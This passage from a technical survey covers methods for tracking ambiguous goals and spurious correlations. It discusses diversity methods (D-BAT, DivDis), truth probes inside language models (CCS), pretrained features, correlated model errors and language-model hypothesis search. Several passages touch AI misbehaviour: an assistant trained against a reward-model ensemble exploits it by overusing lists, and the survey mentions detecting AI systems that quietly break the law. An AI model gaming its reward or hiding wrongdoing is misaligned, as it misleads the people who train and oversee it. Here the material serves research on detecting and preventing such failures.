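If the spurious ratio is 0, every unlabelled point comes from the top-right or bottom-left quarter. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second hypothesis contradicts the spurious rule on all of these points. Both the true rule and the inverse of the spurious rule do this, but the inverse gets every training point wrong, so D-BAT recovers the true rule. Sequential DivDis needs disagreement on only half the points. It finds the diagonal boundary from the bottom-left to the top-right corner, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on half the unlabelled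 points.

If the ratio is 0.5, the unlabelled points cover all four quarters evenly. D-BAT's penalty is then lowest when the second hypothesis contradicts the spurious rule everywhere, even where that rule is right. D-BAT therefore learns the inverse of the spurious rule, which mislabels all the training data. The training loss can't prevent this, because the penalty becomes infinite when both hypotheses are certain of the same answer. Sequential DivDis succeeds because its second hypothesis has to agree with the spurious rule in the two training quarters, which contain half the unlabelled points. It can then be independent of that rule only by disagreeing with it on all the other points, as the true rule does.

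Between these two cases, the line found by sequential DivDis turns gradually from the diagonal to the vertical. At a spurious ratio r, its angle from the horizontal is

90° − arctan((1 − 2r) / (1 − r)).

At r = 0.25 this is about 56°, and the line misclassifies a third of the points in the top-right and bottom-left quarters. For D-BAT, the proof implies that a few unlabelled points from the training quarters are enough to produce the inverted rule. But in experiments, where classifiers were never completely certain, D-BAT's line also turned gradually. A small neural network that could draw curved boundaries behaved similarly. With D-BAT, it found the true rule only at a ratio of 0, and at 0.25 and 0.5 it misclassified some of the training data.

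The same pattern appeared on images that join a digit to a vehicle. Benoit and colleagues varied how often the digit and vehicle matched in the unlabelled images (the spurious ratio), then tested on images where the two varied independently. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from each method's best value. Neither training more hypotheses nor changing the weight of the diversity penalty made up for the loss. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance because the unlabelled images no longer distinguished the two features.

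The effect was smaller on the CelebA photographs, where hair colour was the label and gender was the spurious feature. The table gives average accuracy.

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at the ratio that Proposition 1 predicts, but using a ratio of 0 instead of 0.5, or the reverse, lowered accuracy by less than two points. The 30-point loss came from a small network on artificial images, so it is probably not typical. Average accuracy can also hide larger losses in small subgroups.

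Engineers can't measure the spurious ratio without knowing the true labels, so they have to guess it. ACE only needs them to set a minimum share of disagreements, but a poor guess still hurts its performance. Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 0.1 beat the other methods when the two concepts differed on 10% of the unlabelled examples, but its performance fell as the concepts differed more often. With a minimum of 0.5, it did best when they differed on at least half the examples, and poorly when they differed on fewer.

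### Changing the data can change which network succeeds

The spurious ratio also depends on which spurious rule a network learns first, so the same unlabelled data can work for one network but not another. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT on the two-group CIFAR-10 task by comparing a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is not designed specifically for images, with ResNet18, which is.

The researchers took two artificial ways of labelling the photographs, one easier for MLPs to learn and the other easier for ResNet18. The training set contained only photographs on which both artificial labellings matched the true labelling. They also created two sets of unlabelled data. In each set, one artificial labelling was always the opposite of the true labelling, while the other matched the true labelling half the time. The table gives the accuracy of D-BAT with each network.

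| Labelling that is always the opposite of the truth | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one MLPs favour | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet18 favours | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training data were the same in all four cases. Each network first learned the labelling it was biased towards, and D-BAT then trained a second network to contradict that labelling. This gave the true answer where the first labelling was always wrong, but did no better than guessing where it was right half the time. When Benoit and colleagues gradually shifted from one set of unlabelled data to the other, accuracy fell steadily to near chance for one network and rose for the other.

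This makes it hard to choose a network by its record on other tasks. An engineer who tested both networks on only one of these unlabelled sets would draw the wrong conclusion about the other set. However, the experiment was built to produce the reversal, and it covered only D-BAT.

### Why training can still find recognisable features

Many trivial alternatives satisfy a diversity objective, but training is more likely to find some than others. The agreement scores showed that the hypotheses D-BAT and DivDis found were about as easy for networks to learn consistently as the true labels. Benoit and colleagues point out that this was not guaranteed, because the diversity term could have pushed the heads towards labellings with no learnable structure. A rule that switches between animal and background depending on the camera is probably harder to learn than a rule that uses only one of them,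 so training may not produce it.

On several image tasks, the heads relied on different features that people recognise. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each of two DivDis heads trained on the digits and vehicles. Both heads gave the same label to a training image, but one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so the heat maps for that one image were enough to choose between the heads. In their toy problem with points in a plane, they also made the intended rule harder to learn by adding noise, so that the rule no longer fitted the training data perfectly. DivDis still recovered both rules.

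In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated a well-known and probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They collected images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on them. It separated the training images perfectly by brightness and failed on less biased ones. Their algorithm then produced another classifier. To see what it had learned, they looked at the unlabelled images on which the two classifiers disagreed most. The two most extreme images were enough to show that one classifier relied on brightness and the other on tanks.

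These are real successes, but in each case the researchers had chosen the two features in advance and supplied unlabelled data in which the features varied separately. That made the intended distinction one of the easiest to find. Two ordinary collections of photographs might differ in season, camera and the photographer's habits all at once, and a head could pick up any of these differences. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE's heads match human concepts, but even they used the true test labels to decide which head to compare with which concept.

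### The search for truth inside language models

A similar problem arises when researchers look for a feature inside a language model that represents whether a statement is true. This would be useful because a model can write false statements even when its internal activations contain the right answer. People can't simply train a detector on labelled examples if the questions are too hard for them to answer.

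Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), enters each question twice, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both versions and removes the average effect of the words "Yes" and "No". It then trains a *probe*, a simple classifier on the activations, which gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

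[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second term stops the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the same condition. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. The theorem shows that consistency alone can't identify truth, but not that training would find this probe or that a simple probe could represent it. The inverted head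 also has a counterpart here, because a perfectly consistent probe for falsehood has the same loss as one for truth, so CCS needs outside information to tell them apart.

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and two simpler methods on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three could tell positive reviews from negative without labels. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

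When the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, example answers showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the right answer.

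Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the film-review test may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than learning her opinion itself. Any interpretation of an alternative is therefore also a hypothesis, and several interpretations can fit the same evidence.

Burns suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

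Later work has tried to remove the distractions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts fall into different clusters, this removes much of the difference between them before the probe is trained. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The paper also includes a task on which the method was expected to fail, where the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favoured mentioning the sun.

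In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, some that used no labels and others that learned from labels on easier questions. They ran most tests on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character agreed with one of the proposed solutions. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that features reduce accuracy more when they are more prominent to the model.

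Telling the model which concept to use often did not produce labels that matched that concept. Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual correctness of political statements, but nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes, which supports keeping several candidates. On comments from a news site, however, the ensembles' labels matched toxicity about as closely as, or more closely than, the sexual explicitness that the prompt asked about. No method did well consistently.

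### What would show that an alternative is meaningful?

Labels from the new situation are the most direct test of whether a head matches the intended concept, and a few can be enough. On Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlation, DivDis with 4 such labels did better than two methods that retrained on 128. But labels can't always distinguish a sound rule from one that happens to be right on the examples tested, such as the inverted background head. They also show which head to use, but not whether the others were worth keeping. This matters because trivial hypotheses could needlessly restrict an agent that acts cautiously across all of its hypotheses.

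Changing one property at a time is a more informative test. If an engineer replaces the grass behind a cow with sand, an animal classifier keeps its answer and a background classifier changes it. A head that switches between the two rules changes its answer for one camera but not the other. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises a related idea, which is to find the easiest intervention that makes two candidates disagree. This could help find the alternatives most likely to diverge soon. But someone still has to decide which interventions to consider and how to measure their difficulty, and changing a few pixels might be easy without mattering to anyone.

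The property must also vary in the available data or be something that an engineer can change. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that look for features whose link to the label is stable across environments. If the environments don't vary the spurious feature in distinguishable ways, even unlimited data may not identify the stable feature. In one setting where they do, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how differently the environments affect the spurious correlation.

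Engineers can also test a method by planting a distraction, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the words "Banana" and "Shed". If heads separate according to an irrelevant stamp added to half the photographs, the method is picking up whatever is prominent. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only the distractions engineers thought to plant.

All of these tests depend on a person's purpose. Sensor noise is a trivial feature for someone sorting photos of animals, but the intended feature for an investigator trying to identify the camera that took them. A diversity objective contains no information about that purpose, so people have to supply it through labels, chosen interventions or a description of the task. Canavan and colleagues warn that this may be impossible in some of the most important applications, such as detecting AI systems that break the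 law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could label real examples to check the detector, and its failure might stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

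## Do pretrained features reveal the distinctions that matter, or hide them?

People supply the purpose, but each hypothesis has to be expressed in a network's features. Most of the methods above start from *pretrained features*, the internal representation a model learned from broad data before the task at hand. If these features merge two things that people distinguish, heads placed on top of them cannot separate the two.

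### What a head can express

Let a be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let b be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Suppose a frozen backbone, whose weights no longer change, turns each photograph into two numbers, (b, s·a). The constant s sets how strongly the backbone represents the animal. A linear head multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive.

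In the training data, a always equals b. Every cow becomes (1, s) and every camel becomes (−1, −s), so gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the direction (1, s). A cow on sand then gets a score proportional to s² − 1. The last column of the table is for a backbone that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number.

| Animal feature | s | Score for a cow on sand after ordinary training | Weights that use only the animal | Accuracy of those weights |
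|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | almost 100% |
| Faint | 0.1 | −0.99 | (0, 10) | 84% |
| Absent | 0 | −1 | none | 50% |

If the feature is strong, the two cues cancel out and the head favors neither label for the cow on sand. If it is faint, the head confidently mislabels the cow. A better head exists, but it needs a weight of 10 instead of 1, which amplifies the noise along with the signal and makes the usual penalty on squared weights 100 times as large. It also gets 16% of the training photographs wrong, while a background classifier gets almost none wrong, so it may not fit the data well enough to count as a hypothesis. If the feature is absent, every head can respond only to the background, and a diversity objective can produce only trivial differences between heads, such as inverted answers.

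A feature can also be present in a form that a linear head can't use. Suppose the second number records whether the animal matches its usual background, so the backbone outputs (b, a·b). Multiplying the two numbers gives the animal. But the cow photographs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the camel photographs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates the cows from the camels.

DivDis and D-BAT normally train the backbone too, so they start from the pretrained features but aren't limited to them. Faint features are still at a disadvantage. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended feature only if it is much less noisy than the spurious one, and a new last layer needs larger weights to amplify a feature that makes up a small share of the representation.

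### Often the feature is already there

A classifier can make the same mistakes whether it represents a feature weakly or not at all. To find out which is true, researchers can replace its last layer with one fitted on labelled examples in which the features vary independently.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds in which the type of bird and the background were completely correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. The same network reached 94% on birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background more weight.

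They then fitted new last layers on small balanced sets for four standard tasks. The training data for these tasks contain some exceptions to the spurious correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The Group DRO method uses subgroup labels throughout training.

| Task | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
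| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Changing one layer worked about as well as changing how the whole network was trained. A follow-up paper, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), explains why. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training scored 68.8%. After both networks got a new last layer, the Group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinary one 91.1%, so Group DRO's advantage had come mostly from weighting the features better rather than learning better ones.

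Kirichenko and colleagues measured which features a network contains, whereas Shah and colleagues measured which ones it uses. This difference explains why these results seem to contradict the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks ignore a complicated feature when a simple one is available. Kirichenko and colleagues also got a worst-group accuracy of 0% when they trained networks, without pretraining, on images that join a simple digit to something harder, with the two halves completely correlated. A new linear layer could still recover the harder half when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. If just 1% of the training images broke the correlation, a new linear layer could recover the vehicle too, almost as accurately as if the network had trained on vehicles alone.

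So a pretrained model is most likely to lack the intended feature when the spurious one is much simpler and perfectly correlated with it. These are also the cases where ambiguity tracking is most needed. DivDis still did well on digits and vehicles, presumably because its objective also trains the backbone and can create the missing feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a simpler or stronger spurious feature slows the learning of the intended one. The two features formed in separate parts of the network, which helps explain why reweighting them works.

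A network can learn the relevant feature in pretraining, before it sees the task. Izmailov and colleagues took a network that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer, and got 88.2%. A larger network with more pretraining got 94.0%, and training it on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. However, the larger network's pretraining data included many of the same bird species as labelled categories. Those labels already marked the distinction that the network was supposed to discover, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

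Results are weaker where pretraining helps less. On the chest X-rays with drains, Izmailov and colleagues found that a new last layer often improved little, and they suggest that the original layer already weighted the features correctly. If so, the remaining errors come from the features, which would fit DivDis's small gain on the same images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that on medical images a new last layer could raise worst-group accuracy but was still susceptible to spurious correlations.

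Retraining only a network's last layer may only partly correct a strong bias learned from ordinary photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, while people classify them by shape. On images where the two conflict, Kirichenko and colleagues raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures. A network trained on those images from the start reached 81.4%.

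All these experiments also relied on labelled examples that break the correlation. They show that a good head exists on the features, but a diversity objective has to find that head without those labels.

### Choosing better questions

Pretrained features can also help identify which examples to label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, fine-tuned image networks on a small starting set and then repeatedly labelled the images on which the network was least confident. On Waterbirds, this gave an average accuracy 11 points higher than labelling random images, and it needed only a fifth of the labels to match the final accuracy of random labelling. The method selected a disproportionate number of images of birds on the wrong background, although nobody had marked those images.

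Without pretraining, networks of the same design gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and sometimes did worse. The amount of pretraining data also mattered. On wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on the larger of two versions of ImageNet gained about 9 points, while one pretrained on the smaller version gained nothing. Doubling the network's depth made no visible difference.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* warns that this strategy misses the images on which a classifier is confidently wrong. The numerical example suggests that both results can be right. When the animal feature is strong, a cow on sand scores 0, so a learner that selects the images it is uncertain about picks it. When the feature is faint, the same image scores −0.99 and the learner skips it. Pretraining would then help by strengthening faint features.

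Tamkin and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They tested it by fitting a linear classifier to predict both the bird type and the background. It got 40% right on pretrained features and 31% on untrained ones, where chance is 25%. The difference is modest, so something else may also contribute, such as pretrained networks having more accurate confidence levels.

The other gains were smaller, about 2 points on photographs where people usually appeared near buildings and 1 point on product reviews. In preliminary tests on tissue samples and satellite images, asking about uncertain examples did no better than asking about random ones. Those images look little like the pretraining data, so the features that distinguish them were probably faint.

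### The same images can produce different features

Benoit and colleagues compared networks pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs but with different architectures and training methods. Some learned to predict ImageNet's labels, while others learned without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image (MAE) or by giving similar outputs for different crops of it (DINO). ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds with complete correlation and ordinary accuracy for Office-Home, with two hypotheses for each diversity method.

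| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

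Pretraining usually helped a lot, but no network was best on every dataset. The transformer pretrained with labels was the best choice for Office-Home, but on Waterbirds, DivDis did worse with it than ordinary training did. The best network beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points, so an engineer who picks a reasonable network without testing it could lose more than diversification usually gains.

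Missing features can't explain all of this. With DINO's features, ordinary training reached 55.5% on Office-Home and D-BAT reached 61.6%, but DivDis reached only 10.3%, so DivDis failed to use information that the features contained. The comparison therefore tests combinations of features, objective and training settings, and a low score does not always mean that the features hide the distinction.

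Benoit and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which pretrained network would work best with D-BAT and DivDis. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy but fell well short of the best result in every column for both methods. Izmailov and colleagues found that more accurate networks also had better features, across 78 networks on Waterbirds. Both findings can hold, because a network can represent birds well and still be a bad starting point for a diversity objective. The studies also used different methods. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy on the task's own training distribution and fit the last layer with balanced labels, while Benoit and colleagues measured accuracy on a different dataset and had no such labels during training.

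### Image models trained on captions

Larger and more varied pretraining data might remove these problems. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million images and their captions, so that a picture and a matching description get similar representations. People can use it *zero-shot*, without training it on the task, to classify a photograph by checking whether its representation is closer to that of "a waterbird" or "a landbird".

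CLIP still relies on backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested a different version of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 51.3% and SigLIP 2's was 50.9%, both about the same as guessing.

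The features themselves look much better than these scores. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 images and compared each image's representation with the sum of the representations of its two parts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the caption-trained models SigLIP 2 and CLIP averaged 0.91 and 0.82, while a comparable network trained on ImageNet labels averaged 0.72. The caption-trained models therefore store a scene roughly as object plus background, which is close to the ideal case for a linear head. Part of the similarity may arise because CLIP places all natural images in a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have somewhat similar directions.

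Other work has also found that the information is present in pretrained features. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) found that CLIP relies on spurious features but that a linear classifier can extract the intended ones. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a test in which CLIP recognised only about 42% of spiders on a beach, apparently because it associates beaches with crabs.

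*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) takes the opposite view, that CLIP separates spurious attributes well and classes poorly. Its evidence includes two-dimensional maps of CLIP's features. Such maps mostly show the strongest differences between images, and a linear head can still read a feature that is too faint to form visible clusters. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the features that distinguish classes are faint or absent.

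A more substantial dispute is over how much backgrounds matter in real photographs. The CounterAnimal dataset contains 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, and *SwordBench* (2026) describes a significant drop in CLIP's accuracy in the uncommon ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't account for the drop, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that comparing accuracy between the two groups can't diagnose what a model relies on. Pictures of an animal in an unusual place may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd pose or poor light. Waterbirds avoids this problem by using the same birds on both backgrounds, but its images are artificial.

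Vision-language models also inherit spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examined real questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and identified 124 kinds of spurious correlation behind the errors. The best of 15 models from mid-2025 scored 37.1% on questions selected for being hard. Fine-tuning on examples of some correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds that the training had not covered, which suggests that the models already had most of the necessary features but weighted them badly.

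Zaazou and Thomas pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged CLIP's representations of the resulting images, so that the backgrounds contributed the same constant to every object's average. They then trained CLIP to output an object's average whatever background it appeared on. With the new features, a linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy above 90% after training on Waterbirds data in which bird type and background were completely correlated.

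This solves the benchmark by removing the ambiguity instead of tracking it. The researchers decided in advance that the background was irrelevant and trained the model to discard it. If someone later wanted to sort the photographs by habitat, the features needed to do so, which had been strong, would be faint or absent. An agent that does not yet know which reading people intend needs features that support both.

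### Would a different backbone make different mistakes?

An engineer who doubts one backbone's features could use several backbones, but they may all miss the same distinctions. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much the accuracy of each of 89 vision models depended on spurious cues, class by class. Across classes, the results for two models of different kinds had an average correlation of 0.69, so models tended to rely on spurious cues for the same classes.

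Ensembles of reward models can work better when their members are pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model. This happened 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately. Separate pretraining still had an advantage when the models were scaled from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

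The assistant overused lists even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Training a policy to get high reward moves it towards answers far from that data.

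Some methods fall between sharing a whole backbone and pretraining a new one, and take less compute than pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles made with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices inside the network, prevented the exploitation of reward errors better than ensembles of linear heads. We would expect this from the numerical example, because a linear head can only reweight the backbone's final features, while changes inside the network can strengthen a faint feature or combine tangled ones. HyRe, which uses 100 heads on one reward model, is closer to the end of this range that takes less compute but is more limited.

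*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of over 350 language models, including models from different companies. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

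Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key rather than shared misconceptions, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong. But later tests found similar patterns on other kinds of question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the correlation almost unchanged.

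*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so voting rejected some right answers that a minority of models had given, though some of those may have been lucky guesses. This favours keeping minority hypotheses and asking about them rather than choosing by majority vote.

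These findings are compatible with the benefit that Eisenstein and colleagues found from separate pretraining, because models can differ enough for averaging them to help and still share the same large biases. The benefit may not last in more capable models, since the models in that study were small and Kim and colleagues found that errors become more alike as accuracy rises. The convergence that the natural abstractions hypothesis predicts would be reassuring if the shared concepts were also ours, but models also converge on the same wrong answers, so the concepts they share need not be ours.

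### Can interpretability tools list the splits?

Interpretability researchers try to identify what the parts of a network represent. If they could reliably list the features of a pretrained model, each feature that matched the label in training would be a candidate for a split, and nobody would need to train heads in the hope of finding it.

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can name, such as water or feathers. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used these features to suppress spurious correlations. The method divides the training images by whether the spurious cue is present, finds the features that are more active when it is, and sets them to zero. It needs a threshold that helps the worst-performing group without harming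 the others too much. So the dictionary helps an engineer act on a distinction only if someone already knows the distinction and has images sorted by it.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) needs less information. It breaks down the weights of CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 directions and describes each in words, without using any images. Because that is too many for a person to check, GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each description related to backgrounds or locations. Removing every direction that scored 3 or more made CLIP more robust on Waterbirds. The researchers still had to tell GPT-5-mini to look for backgrounds, but a phrase is much easier to supply than a sorted set of images, and the other descriptions can still be used to look for different concepts.

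A search for unknown splits has to work without even that phrase. The method in *From What to How* (2025) comes closest to doing so. It automatically flags components of CLIP that contribute more than expected to confident predictions of a class, and people then inspect what those components represent. This uncovered more than 220 failures, including spurious visual correlations and errors caused by writing in the image or by ambiguous words. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and CLIP's representation of the label covers both. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but considerably worse at handling ambiguous labels. Larger versions of CLIP did better on both.

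The crane case is very close to what ambiguity tracking needs, because it reveals two readings of one label that an engineer may not have noticed. But the tool only flags a component, and a person still has to interpret it and decide whether it is an error or a legitimate part of the concept.

A feature that is easy to find can still be hard to isolate. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that linear layers could predict both the label and the spurious feature well from pretrained representations, but that removing the spurious feature was not straightforward even with full knowledge of it. Two features can each be easy to predict and still share some directions, so that deleting one damages the other.

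Like a linear head, these tools are also limited to what the network represents. If a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin, even a complete inventory of its features would not include "get the coin".

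## Can language models propose the alternatives and keep them in mind?

A language model can write down what a goal or label might mean, using what people have written about similar cases. Interpretability tools can list only the features a network already has, and diversity objectives need unlabelled examples on which heads can differ. For Armstrong's survey agent, a language model could list the click, the smile and how the person feels as possible meanings of "happy", and generate the question of whether a cheerful robot counts. People can read these alternatives and choose among them, and the list is short enough to test one by one.

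### From guesses to beliefs

*Hypothesis Search* (2023) proposed a basic version of this method for puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. A language model writes candidate rules in English and turns each into a program, and a computer runs the programs to see which rules fit the examples. This worked when the model generated enough candidates, but it could be very expensive.

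Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, add probabilities. Theirs is a particle method in which a language model, instead of chance, suggests the changes. When a new example arrives, the method does the following:

1. The language model reads the examples and the current hypotheses, then proposes new or revised ones. Each has an English description and a Python program.
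2. The computer runs every program on all the examples so far.
3. Each hypothesis gets a weight, which is its prior probability multiplied by how well its program fits. Shorter descriptions have higher priors.
4. The method copies hypotheses with high weights and drops those with low ones.

In one task, the learner sees some numbers from a set and has to work out the rule that defines the set. Suppose the examples are 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, and the language model has proposed the three rules below. Each extra word in a rule's description divides the rule's prior by about 2.7. The method assumes that 1% of examples are mislabelled, so an example multiplies a rule's weight by 0.99 if it fits and 0.01 if it doesn't.

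| Rule | Probability after 30, 31, 33 | Probability after all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers around 30 (25 to 35) | 87% | almost 0% |
| Multiples of 3 | 1% | 7% |
| Multiples of 3, plus 31 | 12% | 93% |

The last rule is two words longer than "multiples of 3", so its prior is about 7 times lower. But under "multiples of 3", 31 has to be a mistake, which makes that rule's likelihood 99 times lower.

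A learner with room for only 20 hypotheses would usually drop "multiples of 3" after the third number. The language model can propose it again when 24 arrives, but the surviving hypotheses influence what it proposes, so the order of the examples matters. People show the same effect. If they see 31 early, they tend to stick with "numbers around 30", and if they see it late, they tend to settle on multiples of 3 and ignore the 31. The method reproduces both patterns, which is a success for a model of human thinking but a flaw in an ambiguity tracker, because the same evidence should lead to the same beliefs in any order.

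The learner can also use its hypotheses to choose the question whose answer it expects to change its beliefs most. After the first three numbers, asking whether 60 belongs would separate "numbers around 30" from the two rules about multiples. In a simulated shopping task, this approach produced more informative questions than prompting a language model directly, and identified the customer's preferred product more often.

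The list of hypotheses can be very short. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested the method on 250 hidden procedures for transforming lists of numbers. Limited to five proposals, the method predicted which procedures people would find difficult far better than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000 candidates for each new example. *Language and Experience* (2025) tracked 20 candidate theories of how a simple video game works, although a game with five objects allows more than 10^20 theories.

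### Is the right reading among the proposals?

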